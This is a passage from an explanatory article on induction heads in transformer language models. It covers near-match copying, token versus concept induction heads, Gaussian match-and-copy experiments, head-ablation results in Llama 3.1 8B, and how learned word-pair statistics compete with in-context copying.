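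By contrast, the exact one-position shift in Scherlis's test lost only 1% of the head's benefit. A pattern from another text does more damage because it may direct attention elsewhere at the position where the circuit needs a copy. The scrubbing result is therefore compatible with a circuit that relies mostly on the previous token.

### Near matches as a fallback

Matching similar but unequal tokens is an error in verbatim copying, but it can help in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues propose that the heads that continue exact repetitions can also continue approximate ones. If the text contains A* followed by B*, and later contains A, which resembles A*, such a head could raise the score of B, a token similar to B*. They suggest that large models use this "nearest neighbour" rule for much of their in-context learning.

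The match score allows for this without a separate mechanism. In the earlier example of 1,000 unrelated positions, 64-dimensional copies and a scaling factor of 10, an exact match scoring 1 gets about 81% of the attention and a similar token scoring 0.8 gets about 11%. If the text contains no exact match, the similar token gets about 58%. Near matches therefore affect the output mainly when no better match is available.

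Whether this helps depends on which tokens the trained maps treat as similar. Matching two spellings of the same word is probably useful, but matching unrelated tokens because their compressed copies happen to overlap is not. Induction also spreads to tokens near B, which can promote a suitable variant of B but weakens exact repetition.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Larger models also have heads that copy meaning more directly. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues look for them using repeated random text that ends in a multi-token word. They replace the first half of the text with other tokens, so the model can no longer copy from it. Then, at the position just before the word, they restore the output one head had on the intact text.

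If restoring a head raises the probability of the word's *second* token one position later, that head probably carries information about the whole word. Feucht and colleagues call such a head a concept induction head. To find token induction heads, they replace the word with random tokens and measure the probability of the next token. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to the first piece of the word, while its concept heads attend to the last piece. Models tend to store the meaning of the whole word at that last piece.

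To see what each group does, they replaced the heads' outputs with their averages over unrelated texts. They tested four models with about seven or eight billion parameters on lists of ten items, which the model had to repeat or transform. In Llama 2 7B, the results were:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
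| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Mostly intact | Impaired |

Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia 6.9B. The two groups of heads overlap, and one head in Llama 2 7B scored highly on both kinds of attention.

With 32 token heads disabled, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence instead of repeating it, leaving out a phrase and reordering others. Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Both models found the right passage and kept its meaning, so the failure was in copying B verbatim. However, Llama 2 7B could still copy lists of English words without its token heads, so success on such lists is weak evidence for the two-head circuit.

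Another experiment moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian into one that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". These heads therefore seem to copy a meaning that the model can express in several languages, rather than a particular token.

Feucht and colleagues also cite Yin and Steinhardt's objection to the broader proposal of Olsson and colleagues. Yin and Steinhardt argue that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on function vector heads, whose outputs indicate which task to perform, and not on token induction heads. This objection does not weaken the evidence on verbatim copying, because performance on the nonsense test depends so strongly on token induction heads.

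### Matching without a vocabulary

A model with a fixed vocabulary might learn a separate match for each common token instead of a general rule. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, ruled this out by replacing tokens with continuous random vectors. Each text consists of new vectors e_1 to e_T with normally distributed coordinates. One position t is the hidden match, and the last vector and the target are

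query = C e_t + noise
target = W e_(t+1) + noise.

The matrices C and W are the same in every text. In the default setting, C multiplies e_t by about 0.69, so the query never contains an exact copy. No vector has a special marker or reappears in a later text, so a model can succeed only by finding the vector most related to the query and copying the one after it.

Small transformers reliably learned to match and copy repeated tokens. The error stayed level, then dropped sharply as the scores for previous-token and induction attention rose to nearly 1. With enough training, the error approached the minimum set by the noise in the target. Gonon and colleagues tested models with up to 32 layers, 1,024 positions and 1,024 input dimensions. Training failed under some poor settings, but every model that solved the task had high scores for both kinds of head.

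The learned circuit also worked on other data. With its attention layers frozen and only new input and output maps trained, the model reached 90% accuracy on a task with handwritten characters, using at most a third of the computation that training from scratch required. Recurrent and state-space models of similar size did much worse on the original task, even with 30 times as many training steps.

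They also analysed a simplified model with a perfect previous-token head and noise-free training texts. Under several technical assumptions, if training brings the error to zero, the read map keeps growing and its direction approaches the one that best separates right matches from wrong ones. After τ training steps, the smallest gap between a right and a wrong score is about ½ log τ. A wrong position then has at most roughly e^(−½ log τ) = 1/√τ of the right position's weight, so training for 100 times as many steps reduces this limit tenfold. This growth corresponds to an increasing scaling factor b in the earlier noise formula.

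The theorem holds only for training runs that succeed and meet these assumptions. In other runs, the read map came close to the predicted direction but didn't fully reach it. The task also makes matching easier because its vectors are independent and nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. The result shows that noisy input doesn't prevent a model from learning a general match-and-copy rule, but real vocabularies contain many similar tokens that would make matching harder.

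### Removing heads from Llama 3.1 8B

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* tests both kinds of head in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers placed 16 words on a four-by-four grid and gave the model a random walk of 1,400 words, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. Accuracy, measured as the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbours, rose to about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words.

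They ranked the model's 1,024 heads by their attention on repeated random tokens and set the outputs of the top heads to zero:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Spreading probability evenly over the 16 words would give an accuracy of about 0.20, so removing the previous-token heads eliminated most of the accuracy the model had gained from the text. Accuracy also stopped rising as the text grew longer when the top previous-token heads were removed. It still rose without the top induction heads, perhaps because other heads could read the same copies.

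This is strong evidence that the model needs both kinds of head, but the test can't measure how well the model distinguishes the word before an earlier occurrence of the current word from the word after it. Any neighbour of the current word counts as correct, and both of these words are neighbours, so confusing them wouldn't lower the score.

Experiments that remove heads can also underestimate their importance. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that other components partly compensate for the loss of even a single head. Possibly 30% of this compensation comes from layer normalization, which rescales what remains in the residual stream.

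The average internal vectors of the 16 words also formed a grid, with neighbouring words close together. The grid disappeared without the previous-token heads but remained without the induction heads. The researchers explain the grid as a side effect of copying. In their toy model, each word started with a random vector, and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors was enough to produce the grid.

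The toy model adds plain copies, though. The explanation would fail if the copies were in a fully separate subspace. Two adjacent words on a grid have no neighbour in common, so their average vectors would share no part, while those of words two steps apart would. The grid therefore suggests that the copies overlap with ordinary word vectors to some extent. This is only weak evidence about any single write map, because the vectors come from layer 26 of 32, after many other heads have added their outputs.

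### When learned statistics outweigh the copy

A model also predicts from word pairs that it saw often in training, and these may disagree with the current text. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, studied this in a two-layer transformer whose feed-forward layer stores the learned pairs. If both heads attend sharply, the output score of token v after A is approximately

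log π(v | A) + τ f(v) / Σ f(v′).

Here π(v | A) is the learned probability that v follows A, and f(v) is the number of times v has followed A in the current text. The sum runs over all tokens v′, so the fraction is v's share of A's successors. The constant τ sets the strength of the induction head.

Suppose the model has learned that C follows A with probability 0.5 and B follows A with probability 0.0001. If B has followed A every time in the current text, the model ranks B above C only when τ exceeds log(0.5/0.0001), or about 8.5. If B has followed A only half the time, and C never has, τ must exceed about 17. The head may therefore match A and copy B perfectly while the model still ranks C higher, because the copy has too little weight relative to the learned pair.

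The formula depends on the share of matches, not their number, so one earlier "A B" counts as much as ten. The number does matter if the head can attend to a start marker when it finds no match. With a score of 9 for the marker and 10 for each match, one match gets 73% of the attention and ten together get 96%.

Wang and Sato tested the balance on a model trained on pairs of capitals and countries. Each prompt paired a capital with two wrong countries, repeated each pair a varying number of times, and ended with the capital. Over 1,000 prompts, the model usually predicted the more frequent country, and its preference switched when the counts were nearly equal. It fell back on learned pairs more often when the counts were equal, which fits the formula because each candidate gets half of τ. But it also fell back on them more often when one country accounted for nearly all the repetitions, where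 the formula predicts the opposite.

Some failures in their models happened earlier, in matching. A model with absolute position vectors, trained on texts of 256 tokens, mostly failed to attend to the previous token after position 128. If a pair first appeared after that position, the induction head had no usable copy of A to find. Replacing absolute positions with relative ones largely fixed this, and the first layer learned over 90% of the required links. But in this version the links connect the one-step offset to particular tokens, so the circuit doesn't work for tokens that never occurred in training.
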